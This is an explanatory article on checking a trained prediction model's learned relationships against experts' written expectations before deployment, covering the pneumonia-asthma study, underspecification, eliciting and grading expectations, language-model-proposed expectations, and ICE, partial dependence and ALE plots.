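# Checking what a trained model has learned against human expectations before deployment

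## What is checked, and why accurate predictions do not settle it

A trained model is a formula or program whose numerical settings a computer has fitted to past cases. A bank fits one to old loans to estimate the chance that a new borrower will default, and a hospital can use old records in the same way to estimate the chance that a new patient will die. The model's input variables, or features, are the quantities it receives about each case, such as age, income or blood pressure. Its output is a prediction, often a probability.

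Before anyone uses a model, developers normally measure how well it predicts. They keep some past cases, called held-out data, out of training and then compare the model's predictions for those cases with what happened. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases that the model classifies correctly. Another common score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that had the outcome than to a randomly chosen case that did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

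Checking what a model has learned means examining its learned relationships, which are the ways its prediction changes when one or more inputs change. Suppose a reviewer raises the income on a loan application from 30,000 to 60,000, leaves everything else alone, and sees the predicted risk of default fall from 8% to 5%. That fall is a learned relationship. People who know lending will have views about which way the risk should move. These views are written down beforehand as expectations, and the check compares them with what the model does. A difference between the two is a mismatch, which doesn't by itself show whether the model or the expectation is wrong. The reviewer needs no record of outcomes for this comparison and can even make up the applicant.

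Monitoring after launch is a separate activity, in which staff check whether new cases still resemble the training cases and whether predictions still match outcomes. This is useful because, as Weld and Bansal (2018) point out in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, the cases a model is used on can differ from those it was trained on and can keep changing, partly because of the model's own influence. But monitoring detects a harmful learned relationship only after the model has affected decisions about real people, and evidence about slow outcomes such as loan default can take years to arrive.

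### The pneumonia study

A frequently cited case of an accurate model that had learned a dangerous relationship comes from American medicine in the 1990s. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes their data on 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 hospitals in 23 states and discharged between July 1987 and December 1988. About 11% of the patients died. Clinical experts picked 46 input variables with a known or suspected link to death, including age, breathing rate, several blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained its models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and held out the other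 4,352.

The researchers understood that accuracy alone was the wrong measure for this job, because sending home a patient who then dies is far worse than admitting one who would have recovered anyway. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used a program that learns if-then rules and gradually increased the weight of the first error relative to the second. Some of their results on the held-out patients follow.

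| Cost of a missed death, relative to a needless "high risk" label | Patients labelled low risk | Deaths among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 422 | 89.9% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 88 | 73.6% |
| 30 | 34.9% | 15 | 44.6% |
| 80 | 6.6% | 1 | 16.9% |

The clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled "low risk" to die. The model in the third row meets that target but scores very poorly on accuracy. The model in the first row has excellent accuracy, though labelling every patient low risk would have been right 89.6% of the time.

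Cooper and colleagues therefore scored their models by the share of deaths among the patients predicted to survive. They compared eight methods, including logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs converted to a probability), neural networks and the rule learner. All eight did well on this measure. Fewer than 1.5% of patients died among the roughly 30% that each method ranked as safest.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the rule learner produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors would expect the reverse, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana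 (2017), a member of the original team, adds in lecture slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner. This explanation is a clinical judgement about the data. The 46 inputs described patients on arrival and did not record who went to intensive care, so the models could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the treatment.

If a hospital had used such a model to decide whom to admit, asthma patients would have looked safe to send home, where they would not have received the care that had kept them alive.

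The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression; on the 14,199 patients the gap was about 0.02. The team still judged them too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but that error was in a single weight that anyone could read and change. The team could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks too, for instance by retraining them without that input, but they worried about what other problems the networks might contain. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women with pneumonia. If these women also received especially aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known.

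Later work confirmed this worry. Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model to the same 14,199 patients, with the same split into training and held-out cases. This kind of model adds up one curve per input, and a reader can inspect each curve. Theirs also had ten terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The model had learned the asthma pattern, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for patients with a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had not recognised these last two relationships as problems. The researchers suspect that early and aggressive care explains them too, but say this needs investigating before anyone edits the model.

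### Why the held-out score could not expose the danger

The held-out patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and doctors there had treated both groups in the same way. Asthma patients in both groups had received intensive care, and most had survived. A model that predicted a low risk for the held-out asthma patients was therefore right and scored well.

In symbols, the models estimated

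P(death | findings on arrival, the hospital care that such patients usually received),

while a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs

P(death | findings on arrival, treatment at home).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of the asthma patients in the held-out data died, and that 20% would have died at home. If a model gives every patient in a group the same probability p, and a share q of the group dies, the average squared error of its predictions is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². With q = 0.05, a model that predicts 5% has an error of 0.0475. A model that predicts 20%, the figure the doctor needs, has an error of 0.0475 + 0.0225 = 0.07. The dangerous model has the lower error, so correcting the relationship it learned would make its held-out score worse.

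More data of the same kind would not have helped. Cooper and colleagues found that their neural network's error had largely stopped falling by about 3,000 training cases, and they had more than three times as many. They lacked information about patients treated at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would have supplied it, but the researchers rejected that as unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home. Instead, they explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthma patients. Cooper and colleagues planned further work with outpatient data, and described high predictive accuracy as a "necessary, but insufficient" condition for a decision aid that improves care.

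Whether the asthma relationship counts as an error depends on what the model is for. In the 2022 slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, and the model predicts this correctly. But it needs repair before it can guide treatment. An expectation such as "asthma should raise the predicted risk" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the decision the prediction will inform.

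### Underspecification

In the pneumonia data the misleading pattern was strong, and several quite different methods found it. Models can also go wrong when the data contain no such pattern. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and a large group of colleagues, mostly from Google, is the classic statement of this problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can yield many models that are about equally accurate on held-out data. Formally, let R(f) be the expected error of a model f on new cases from the population that supplied the training data, and let F* be the set of models the procedure could return whose R(f) is close to the lowest achievable. The procedure is underspecified if F* has many members. This does harm when those models behave differently on cases unlike the training data, because the held-out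 score gives no grounds for choosing between them. Which model the procedure returns then depends on an arbitrary detail, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random starting values.

Their simplest illustration is a textbook model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day. Both fit the early data equally well, so a forecaster cannot use those data to choose between them. But if the outbreak runs its course, the standard equations give a peak of about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and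 about 4.5% in the second.

The group then tested working systems, in one case using hospital records. An existing model predicts, every six hours, whether a patient will suffer acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of it on data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using three variants of one network component and five random seeds for each. On the standard test data, the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well they picked out the true cases, so they performed almost equally well. The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records, and in a further test they also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. They reasoned that the timing and choice of tests reflect hospital routine and how worried the staff are, while a model of kidney disease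 should depend on the patient's body.

Performance dropped, and the 15 versions differed more from one another. Two versions that differed only in their random seed each reversed many decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. The authors acknowledge that the test is imperfect, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests carry some medical information. Still, in a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time stamps predicted just as well on the standard data, so accurate prediction on that data did not depend on the time of day.

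A second experiment shows that the problem can occur even in a simple model. Polygenic risk scores are weighted sums of genetic variants, and many variants are so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another. The researchers used data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using different stand-ins. All performed about equally well on held-out British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British, and a score's rank in the first group was a poor predictor of its rank in the second (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 means identical order).

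The third experiment tested for gender stereotypes in BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers trained it from scratch five times, then adapted each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. To look for stereotypes, the researchers compared each model's similarity rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating when "a man" replaced "a woman", and repeated this for many professions. The gap between the two ratings tracked the real share of women in each profession loosely in some models, with a correlation of 0.3, and more closely in others, with a correlation of up to 0.7. The more accurate models stereotyped only slightly more, so a developer could have had an accurate model without the strong stereotypes, but could not have identified it from its accuracy.

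These experiments show that underspecification occurs in very different kinds of model. They do not measure how often it causes harm in use, and they probably understate how far equally accurate models can differ, because the researchers mostly varied only random seeds. A check applies only to the trained model that the reviewer examined. Retraining by the same recipe can produce a model that behaves differently, so the reviewer has to repeat the check after retraining. Correcting a model can lower its held-out score when the training data contain a misleading pattern, as with asthma. When the data do not determine the relationship, a developer can often impose the right one with little or no loss of accuracy.

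### Earlier practice

People were checking programs against expert knowledge before most of these methods existed. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules obtained from human specialists. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, survey how developers tested them. They separate verification, which checks that the program matches its specification and contains no internal errors, from validation, which concerns the quality of its decisions. Researchers at Stanford compared MYCIN, a system for treating infections, and ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy, with specialists at the university's medical centre, and found the programs' performance reasonably close to the specialists'. Another program, TEIRESIAS, checked new rules against stored knowledge about the field before they were added to MYCIN.

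Much of O'Keefe and O'Leary's survey applies unchanged to trained models. They warn that a claim such as "95% correct" may be meaningless, because it depends on which cases the testers chose. For example, 95 to 98% of American firms stay solvent in any year, so a system for predicting bankruptcy could classify 95% of firms correctly without identifying one that fails. O'Keefe and O'Leary also distinguish criterion validity, which rests on comparing results with an outside standard, from construct validity, which rests on comparing the system with the theory behind it. Most developers of expert systems relied on criterion validity, but checking learned relationships is closer to construct validity.

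The survey also recommends that the person who validates a system should not be the person who built it. Bank regulators took up the same principle. In May 2000 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a bulletin, *Model Validation* (2000), about the risks of relying on financial models that nobody had properly tested. In announcing it, the OCC asked banks to keep validation independent of model construction where feasible, to audit a model's input data, and to compare its results with actual outcomes after a reasonable period of use. The OCC and the Federal Reserve later replaced the bulletin with broader joint guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which stood until the OCC revised it in 2026.

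### The steps of the check

Before anyone looks inside the model, people who know the field write down how the prediction should respond to each important input, for which cases, and for what decision. A validator then measures what the model does by plotting its predictions as inputs change, estimating how much each input matters, and testing individual predictions against the written statements. The validator compares the results with the expectations and lists every mismatch. For each one, the validator and the experts work out whether the fault lies in the model, the data or the expectation itself. In the pneumonia study, this step required knowledge of intensive care. The developers correct any faults and the validator repeats the measurements, since a change to one relationship can disturb another. Finally, someone with the authority to reject the model decides whether to put it into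 use, and for which purposes.

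## Writing down what experts expect before looking at the model

Suppose a validator shows a credit officer a curve on which the predicted risk of default falls after the age of 60. The officer may explain that pensions are steady and that many older borrowers own their homes outright. If the curve had risen instead, the officer could have pointed to the drop in income at retirement. Both explanations are reasonable, so the officer's approval is weak evidence that the curve is right. A prediction the officer makes before anyone has seen the curve is more informative, because the curve might not match it.

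Writing down expectations early also sets what counts as a pass. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested a rule for deciding when to trust a language model's guesses about a regression. They chose the rule after seeing six datasets, on which it worked fairly well. They then froze the rule and wrote down their criteria for success before fetching any new data. On one of the next six datasets, the rule accepted a harmful guess every time. This failed one of the criteria, so they had to call the result partial. Without written criteria, they could easily have explained that dataset away.

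Many organisations leave such knowledge unwritten. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations, mostly in banking, financial technology and e-commerce. In five of the seven sessions, people largely kept the criteria for a correct output in their heads. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. In two sessions, teams had written rules that software could check, for example that a customer's age lies between 18 and 100, or that the model flags about 5% of cases. These rules check single values and overall rates, so they would not have caught the asthma problem in the pneumonia study. One team planned to write out scenarios and the behaviour it wanted in each, which is much closer to an expectation. The researchers relied on participants'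 accounts and did not inspect the teams' dashboards or alerts.

### Kinds of expectation

In the table, f is the model's prediction, a is lower than b, c is lower than d, and every input not in brackets stays fixed.

| Kind | Exact statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | f(b) ≥ f(a), or f(b) ≤ f(a) | More past accidents never lower a driver's predicted claims |
| Shape (here, saturation) | For equal steps h, f(a + 2h) − f(a + h) is smaller than f(a + h) − f(a) | Each further dose of a drug adds less benefit |
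| Plausible range | L ≤ f ≤ U for every realistic case | No patient has a predicted stay of less than zero days |
| Relative size | One stated step changes f more than another stated step | Ten more years of age raise heart risk more than one more unit of blood pressure |
| Interaction | f(b, d) − f(a, d) is larger than f(b, c) − f(a, c) | A blood thinner raises bleeding risk more at a higher dose of a second one |
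| No effect | f(b) = f(a) | The order of the rows in a file does not matter |
| Not to be used | The input and its obvious stand-ins are absent | An insurer's pricing model does not receive religion |

*Incorporating Shape Knowledge into Regression Models* (Poursanidis, Link and colleagues, 2024) also lets experts specify convexity, meaning that the slope of the curve never decreases, and a "rebound" limit on how far a curve may climb again after falling.

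An expectation that one feature matters more than another needs to specify the size of the change in each. Nobody can test "income matters more than age" until someone says how much income to compare with how many years.

Experts who expect an interaction have to say which scale they mean, because an interaction can appear on one scale and not on another. Suppose a larger loan multiplies every applicant's odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) by 1.65. An applicant with a 2% chance of default then moves to about 3.3%, and one with a 20% chance moves to about 29%. The increase in percentage points is much larger for the riskier applicant, although the odds rise by the same factor for both.

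An expert who marks an input "no effect" is making a claim about the world that evidence could refute, whereas "not to be used" is a rule that applies even if the input would make the model more accurate.

### Grading each expectation by its basis

A mismatch means different things depending on why people held the expectation, so each entry needs a grade.

Physical or logical necessity is the strongest basis for an expectation, provided that its conditions hold. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks that predict how a fluid flows around a cylinder. These networks represent the fluid as a mesh of points, and renumbering the points cannot change the physics. The main network passed this test to the limit of the computer's precision. Mirror symmetry requires a symmetric mesh and symmetric boundaries, and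 those in the test cases were only approximately symmetric. The researchers therefore used it as a stress test and did not treat a violation as proof of a fault.

Some expectations are based on law or policy rather than on beliefs about what predicts the outcome, so no gain in accuracy can justify dropping them. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status.

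Strong evidence means repeated studies or trials that apply to the people and the decision in question. When a model contradicts an expectation based on strong evidence, this usually suggests a problem with the model or its data, though better evidence could change the expectation. Professional judgement is weaker evidence, so when a model contradicts it, the validator should doubt both equally until someone has investigated the cause.

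The reason should be written next to the grade so that others can challenge it. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, set expected directions for models that predict default on five public datasets and published a reason for each direction. For credit cards in Taiwan, Koklev expected a larger credit limit to raise the risk because it means greater exposure. A critic could reply that banks give larger limits to customers they already trust. Koklev also set a direction for marital status, reasoning that single people default more often on average. A compliance officer at an American lender who read that entry would remove marital status from the model.

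### Asking the experts

The expectations should come from people who know how the outcome comes about, how staff record the data, and what the law allows. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer models, relied on clinicians. The pneumonia study needed someone who knew that asthma patients went straight to intensive care. The developers should not write the list alone, since they have usually seen early results.

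Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 developers of optimization models, programs that choose the best plan, such as a set of delivery routes, under given constraints. Like people checking a prediction model, these developers have to turn expert knowledge into exact statements. They said this knowledge was scattered among managers, engineers and users, whose views were partial and sometimes conflicting. One said that people respond best to specific, targeted questions. A good question for a lending model might be: "Two applicants have identical records, except that one earns 30,000 and the other 60,000. Who should get the higher predicted risk, by roughly how much, and why? For which applicants would your answer change?"

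The words "identical records, except" are there because experts' experience comes from whole people, whose characteristics vary together. In an invented example, each extra 10,000 of income lowers the risk of default by 1 percentage point if the loan amount is fixed, and each extra 10,000 borrowed raises the risk by 2 points if income is fixed. Applicants borrow on average 6,000 more for each extra 10,000 they earn. Comparing applicants by income alone therefore gives a change in risk of −1 + 2 × 0.6 = +0.2 points for each extra 10,000 of income. A loan officer may correctly remember high earners defaulting slightly more often, but would be wrong to expect the same from a curve that holds the loan amount fixed.

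Sometimes one input cannot change while all the others stay fixed. If a model receives income, monthly debt payments and the ratio of the two, a change in income must also change the ratio. The written statement should list the inputs that change together.

Experts will disagree. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) outlines SHELF, an established protocol for collecting expert judgements. The experts receive training, answer individually, discuss their answers and then try to reach consensus. They should answer individually first because otherwise they can all adopt the most senior person's view. Their individual answers should stay in the record even after the group agrees. If four officers expect risk to fall and a fifth expects it to rise for the self-employed, the fifth may have spotted an interaction. If the group stays divided,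 the validator can record both views and not use the entry as a pass-or-fail test.

Some disagreements are about the purpose of the model. In Leest and colleagues' focus groups, data scientists tended to call predictions correct if they matched the true rate in the population, while business staff cared whether the model triggered the number of actions they wanted. People have to agree on the purpose before they can usefully discuss any single input.

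The record should include where experts have no view. Koklev assigned no expected direction to ambiguous inputs, including age, whose relationship with default is often U-shaped. The number of inputs with an expected direction ranged from 3 of 8 in one dataset to 41 of 64 in another. Experts with no view on direction can often still give a plausible range or rule out sudden jumps.

Using the training data to fill gaps in the expectations spoils the check, because an expectation taken from that data will agree with a model fitted to it, including on any misleading pattern. Koklev did use the data to confirm directions, which is reasonable for someone building a model. Data also can't always reveal a wrong expectation. When Koklev deliberately forced models to follow the opposite of each expected direction, their AUC fell by 8.6% on average, against 0.9% with the intended directions. But on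 the smallest dataset, which had only 300 test cases, the loss was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Lawless and colleagues also heard that customers nearly always mention some requirement only after they have seen a result, so the list will grow. Late entries are useful as long as each has a date and nobody alters the original ones.

### A worked example

Li and colleagues screen each proposed test before running it, and either retain it, keep it only as a stress test, reject it, or defer it. They rejected a test of airflow past a wing because it assumed that air does not compress. They deferred a conservation test because the reference data did not satisfy conservation closely enough. They argue that a tolerance must be larger than the measurement error, or the test will produce false alarms. They record each retained test on a card that gives its basis, the conditions under which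 it applies, the tolerance, the cases to exclude and the meaning of each result.

The following table is an invented example for a model that predicts the probability that a personal loan applicant will default within two years. A lender uses this prediction to approve or decline applications. Other inputs stay fixed in every row, and "points" are percentage points.

| Expectation | Kind and basis | Tolerance | If it fails |
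|---|---|---|---|
| Each further missed payment in the past two years, up to six, raises the risk or leaves it unchanged | Direction; strong evidence | A fall of more than 0.2 points for at most 2% of applicants | No deployment until the validator finds the cause |
| Raising income from 20,000 to 40,000 lowers the average risk more than raising it from 80,000 to 100,000 | Shape; judgement | The falls differ by at least 0.5 points | Credit officers review the curve |
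| Every predicted risk lies between 0.2% and 70% | Range; judgement | At most 1 applicant in 1,000 outside | Staff decide those applications by hand |
| Going from no missed payments to two raises the risk more than raising the loan from 5,000 to 6,000 | Relative size; strong evidence | True for at least 95% of applicants | Developers investigate both inputs |
| Raising the loan from 5,000 to 15,000 multiplies the odds of default by more at an income of 25,000 than at 75,000 | Interaction; judgement | The average multiplier is at least 5% larger | Developers check whether the data contain enough such loans |
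| Swapping the order of two joint applicants changes nothing | No effect; logical necessity | Rounding error only | Developers fix the code and the validator starts again |
| The model receives neither marital status nor titles such as "Mrs" | Not to be used; law | None | The lender rejects the model |
| Years at current address: officers disagree on direction, but one more year never moves the risk by more than 1 point | Shape; judgement | Larger jumps for at most 1% of applicants | Officers review the curve, and the record marks their explanation as made afterwards |

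The tolerance in the first row corresponds to the normalized monotonicity index used in *Talking Trees*, a 2025 paper on building decision trees with language models. The index is (B − A)/(B + A), where B is the number of cases whose curve never moves in the wrong direction and A is the number of all other cases. If 20 applicants in 1,000 show a reversal, the index is (980 − 20)/1,000 = 0.96. A tiny reversal lowers the index as much as a large one, so the table excludes falls of 0.2 points or less.

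The lender should also agree on the last column in advance. Once a launch date is close, people have a strong reason to decide that a failed test was unimportant.

### Shape knowledge in manufacturing

Poursanidis and colleagues describe a procedure for factories, where each measurement is expensive and datasets are small. Its three steps are inspect, specify and integrate. Developers first fit an ordinary model. An expert inspects plots of its predictions, some near the data and some far from them, and specifies the shapes the curves should have. The developers integrate these shapes by fitting a new model that must have them everywhere. The expert then inspects the new model, and the cycle repeats until nothing looks wrong.

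They compared the constrained models with models from an automated tool that searches for the best fit to the data without using the expected shapes. The milling row below covers one of three alloys and one of two predicted quantities.

| Task | Data points | Expected shapes | Shapes the automated model broke | Its test error | Constrained model's test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness of pressed steel | 60 | 3 | 3 | 16.06 | 17.92 |
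| Roughness after brushing | 125 | 10 | 7.8 on average | 0.0216 | 0.0272 |
| Cutting force in milling | 80 | 6 | 4 | 6.99 | 6.98 |
| Artificial function | 30 | 10 | 8 | 0.047 | 0.032 |

On the real tasks, the automated models predicted about as well as the constrained ones or slightly better, so the broken shapes did not show up in their test scores. The count somewhat exaggerates the problem, though, because a shape counts as broken even if the violation covers a very small region, as in the brushing example.

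The researchers knew the artificial function's true values, so they could measure error on 5,000 new points. The constrained model had clearly lower error. But because they had built the function to satisfy every expected shape, the result shows how much correct expectations help when data are scarce and is no evidence that experts' expectations are correct.

In the milling tasks, the expert had specified how force and roughness should respond to the friction of the tool's coating. At the second inspection the curve looked wrong, and the team found that the data conflicted with these expectations. They decided that a single friction number did not fully describe the coating, so they dropped this one set of expectations and fitted the curve to the data without it.

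That may well have been right. But the expert sees a fitted model before specifying anything, which weakens the procedure as a check. An easy fix is for the expert to write a list of expectations before the first inspection. The friction entry would then stay on file as a mismatch, with the team's explanation beside it, and a later reviewer could question the decision.

### Expectations proposed by language models

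A language model can produce a list like the loan table in seconds. Zou and Liu tested how good such lists are. They gave two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the names and descriptions of a regression's inputs. They asked the models for each input's expected coefficient (its effect on the prediction with the other inputs fixed), a margin of uncertainty and a one-sentence reason. Most of the findings below come from the smaller model.

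On six outside datasets, it gave the same sign as a regression fitted to all the data for between 50% and 88% of the inputs, where random guessing would average 50%. It did much better on three problems that the researchers had generated from known formulas, such as the pressure drop in a pipe. It got the sign of every relevant input right and gave every irrelevant input an effect of exactly zero, but its effect sizes were inaccurate. Proposals about an effect's direction or absence therefore deserve more attention than proposals about its size.

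Agreement with a fitted regression is also an imperfect standard. A language model that expected asthma to raise the risk of death would have scored badly on the pneumonia data. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) has the same problem, because it uses repeated tests on held-out data to decide how far to trust a language model's proposals. Such testing makes sense for improving accuracy, but misleading data could cause the method to discard a correct expectation.

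Asking several models, or the same model several times, adds very little. Zou and Liu found that errors were almost identical across repeated answers, reworded questions and the two companies' models, with correlations of about 0.9 or higher. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Much of the shared error came from the loan officer's mistake described above, because the answers gave each input's effect on its own. Rewording the request did not fix this, so a person has to check each input's proposed direction against the other inputs that vary with it.

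The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. Their 95% intervals contained from 10% to 100% of the fitted coefficients, depending on the dataset. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) describes a prompt that makes the model justify its proposals and score its confidence in them. The justifications are probably more useful than the scores, because an expert can dispute them.

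A simple control is to hide the names of the inputs and ask again. With the names hidden, both models gave effects of zero or close to it, which shows that their earlier answers came from the names, though this test cannot distinguish understanding from memory. When Zou and Liu kept the names but shuffled the descriptions, the answers barely changed on 17 of 28 problems. A misleading name is therefore a danger. A column called "balance" could hold savings or debt, and a language model may guess wrong even when the description makes clear which it is.

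Language models are also poor judges of their own proposals. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), human experts gave ChatGPT's suggested software tests lower marks for correctness than GPT did. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests can sound plausible but be logically invalid. It recommends expert review and comparison with known constraints. Li and colleagues likewise separate suggesting a test from deciding whether it is valid.

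The experts should write their own list first and use the language model's list to look for gaps. Any proposal they adopt needs a basis, a grade and a named person who vouches for it. Zou and Liu warn that the associations in a language model's training text can reflect past discrimination. If the lender's records contain the same bias, the comparison will show no mismatch between the proposal and the trained model.

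## Plotting how predictions change with each input

After recording the expectations, the validator needs to find out how the model's predictions respond to each input. A list of predictions for thousands of applicants is hard to interpret, so validators draw curves. The horizontal axis shows the values of one input, such as income, and the vertical axis shows the prediction or a quantity computed from it. Several kinds of curve look alike but are calculated differently. When inputs are correlated, one kind can show the prediction rising while another shows it falling.

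In the formulas below, f is the model's prediction, v is a value of the input on the horizontal axis, n is the number of cases, and rᵢ is the observed values of all the other inputs for case i.

### One curve per case, and the average of the curves

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows what the model would predict for one case if a single input had other values:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

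To draw an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot for income, the validator chooses a set of income values and makes a copy of one applicant's record for each value. The validator then replaces the income in each copy with its assigned value, runs the model on the copies, and joins the predictions into a curve. Repeating this for other applicants gives one curve per applicant. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these plots because the averaged curve that most people were using hid differences between cases.

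ICE curves that start at very different heights are hard to compare. Centred ICE plots subtract each case's prediction at a reference value of the input, usually the lowest or highest in the data, so every curve is zero at that value and shows only changes from it. A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve, and the slopes differ most where the input's effect depends most on other inputs.

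Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, tried centred curves on simulated records of 3,000 patients whose treatment helped at first and harmed them later. They fitted a Cox model, which assumes that a treatment multiplies the risk by the same factor throughout, and a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees. Only the forest's curves showed the benefit turning into harm. Someone who had written down that they expected this reversal would have caught the Cox model's error from the plot.

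Partial dependence (PD) is the average height of the ICE curves at each value:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ)

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives the steps for age. The analyst sets every patient's age to 20, leaves their other inputs unchanged, runs the model on all the patients, and averages the predictions. The analyst then does the same for 30, 40 and so on up to 80. Plotting the averages gives one line, which is easy to read and to compare with an expectation about the average.

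Averaging can also cancel out effects that are large for every single case. Take the model f = x1·x2, and suppose that x2 is +1 for half of the cases and −1 for the other half. In the first half the prediction equals x1, so each ICE curve rises with a slope of 1. In the other half it equals −x1, so each curve falls with a slope of 1. The average is

PD(v) = ½·v + ½·(−v) = 0

for every v. On this flat line x1 seems to have no effect. An expectation that raising x1 never lowers the prediction would even pass, because a flat line never falls, although the model breaks it for half of the cases.

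The same thing happens with fitted models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated outcome that falls by 6 for each unit of one input when another input is negative, and rises by 6 otherwise. A random forest trained on 1,000 cases had an almost flat PD curve for the first input, while its ICE curves ran clearly upwards and downwards. ICE curves do not show which other input is responsible. To show that, Molnar and colleagues drew a two-way PD plot, which gives the average prediction for each pair of values of two inputs.

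### Correlated inputs

Both ICE and PD change one input while leaving the others alone, which can create unrealistic cases. In the heart data used in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), older patients tend to reach a lower maximum heart rate in a stress test. A PD curve for maximum heart rate therefore includes old patients with the heart rates of young ones. The model had few or no such patients to learn from, so its predictions for them may be almost arbitrary, but they count as much in the average as predictions for realistic patients.

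A small example shows how much damage this can do. It has four real cases, with (x1, x2) equal to (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). The model returns x1 when x1 and x2 differ by at most 1, and 10 otherwise, so its predictions for these cases are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows every ICE curve for x1, with the predictions for real cases in bold, and the PD curve below them.

| | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 | x1 = 3 | x1 = 4 |
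|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case with x2 = 1 | **1** | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Case with x2 = 2 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 10 |
| Case with x2 = 3 | 10 | 2 | **3** | 4 |
| Case with x2 = 4 | 10 | 10 | 3 | **4** |
| PD (average) | 5.5 | 4 | 4.75 | 7 |

The PD curve falls from 5.5 to 4 only because of the 10s, which belong to combinations that never occur in the data. The fall would look like a violation to experts who expect the prediction to rise with x1.

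Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid this problem. The method moves each case only a short distance from its real value:

1. Divide the range of the input into K bins with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K, usually so that each bin holds about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in bin k, predict twice, once with the input at the bin's upper edge and once at its lower edge, and subtract.
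3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Starting from the lowest bin, add up the averages. Then subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

Before the constant is subtracted, the formula is

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)]

where nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, the inner sum covers those cases, and the outer sum covers the bins up to the one that contains v.

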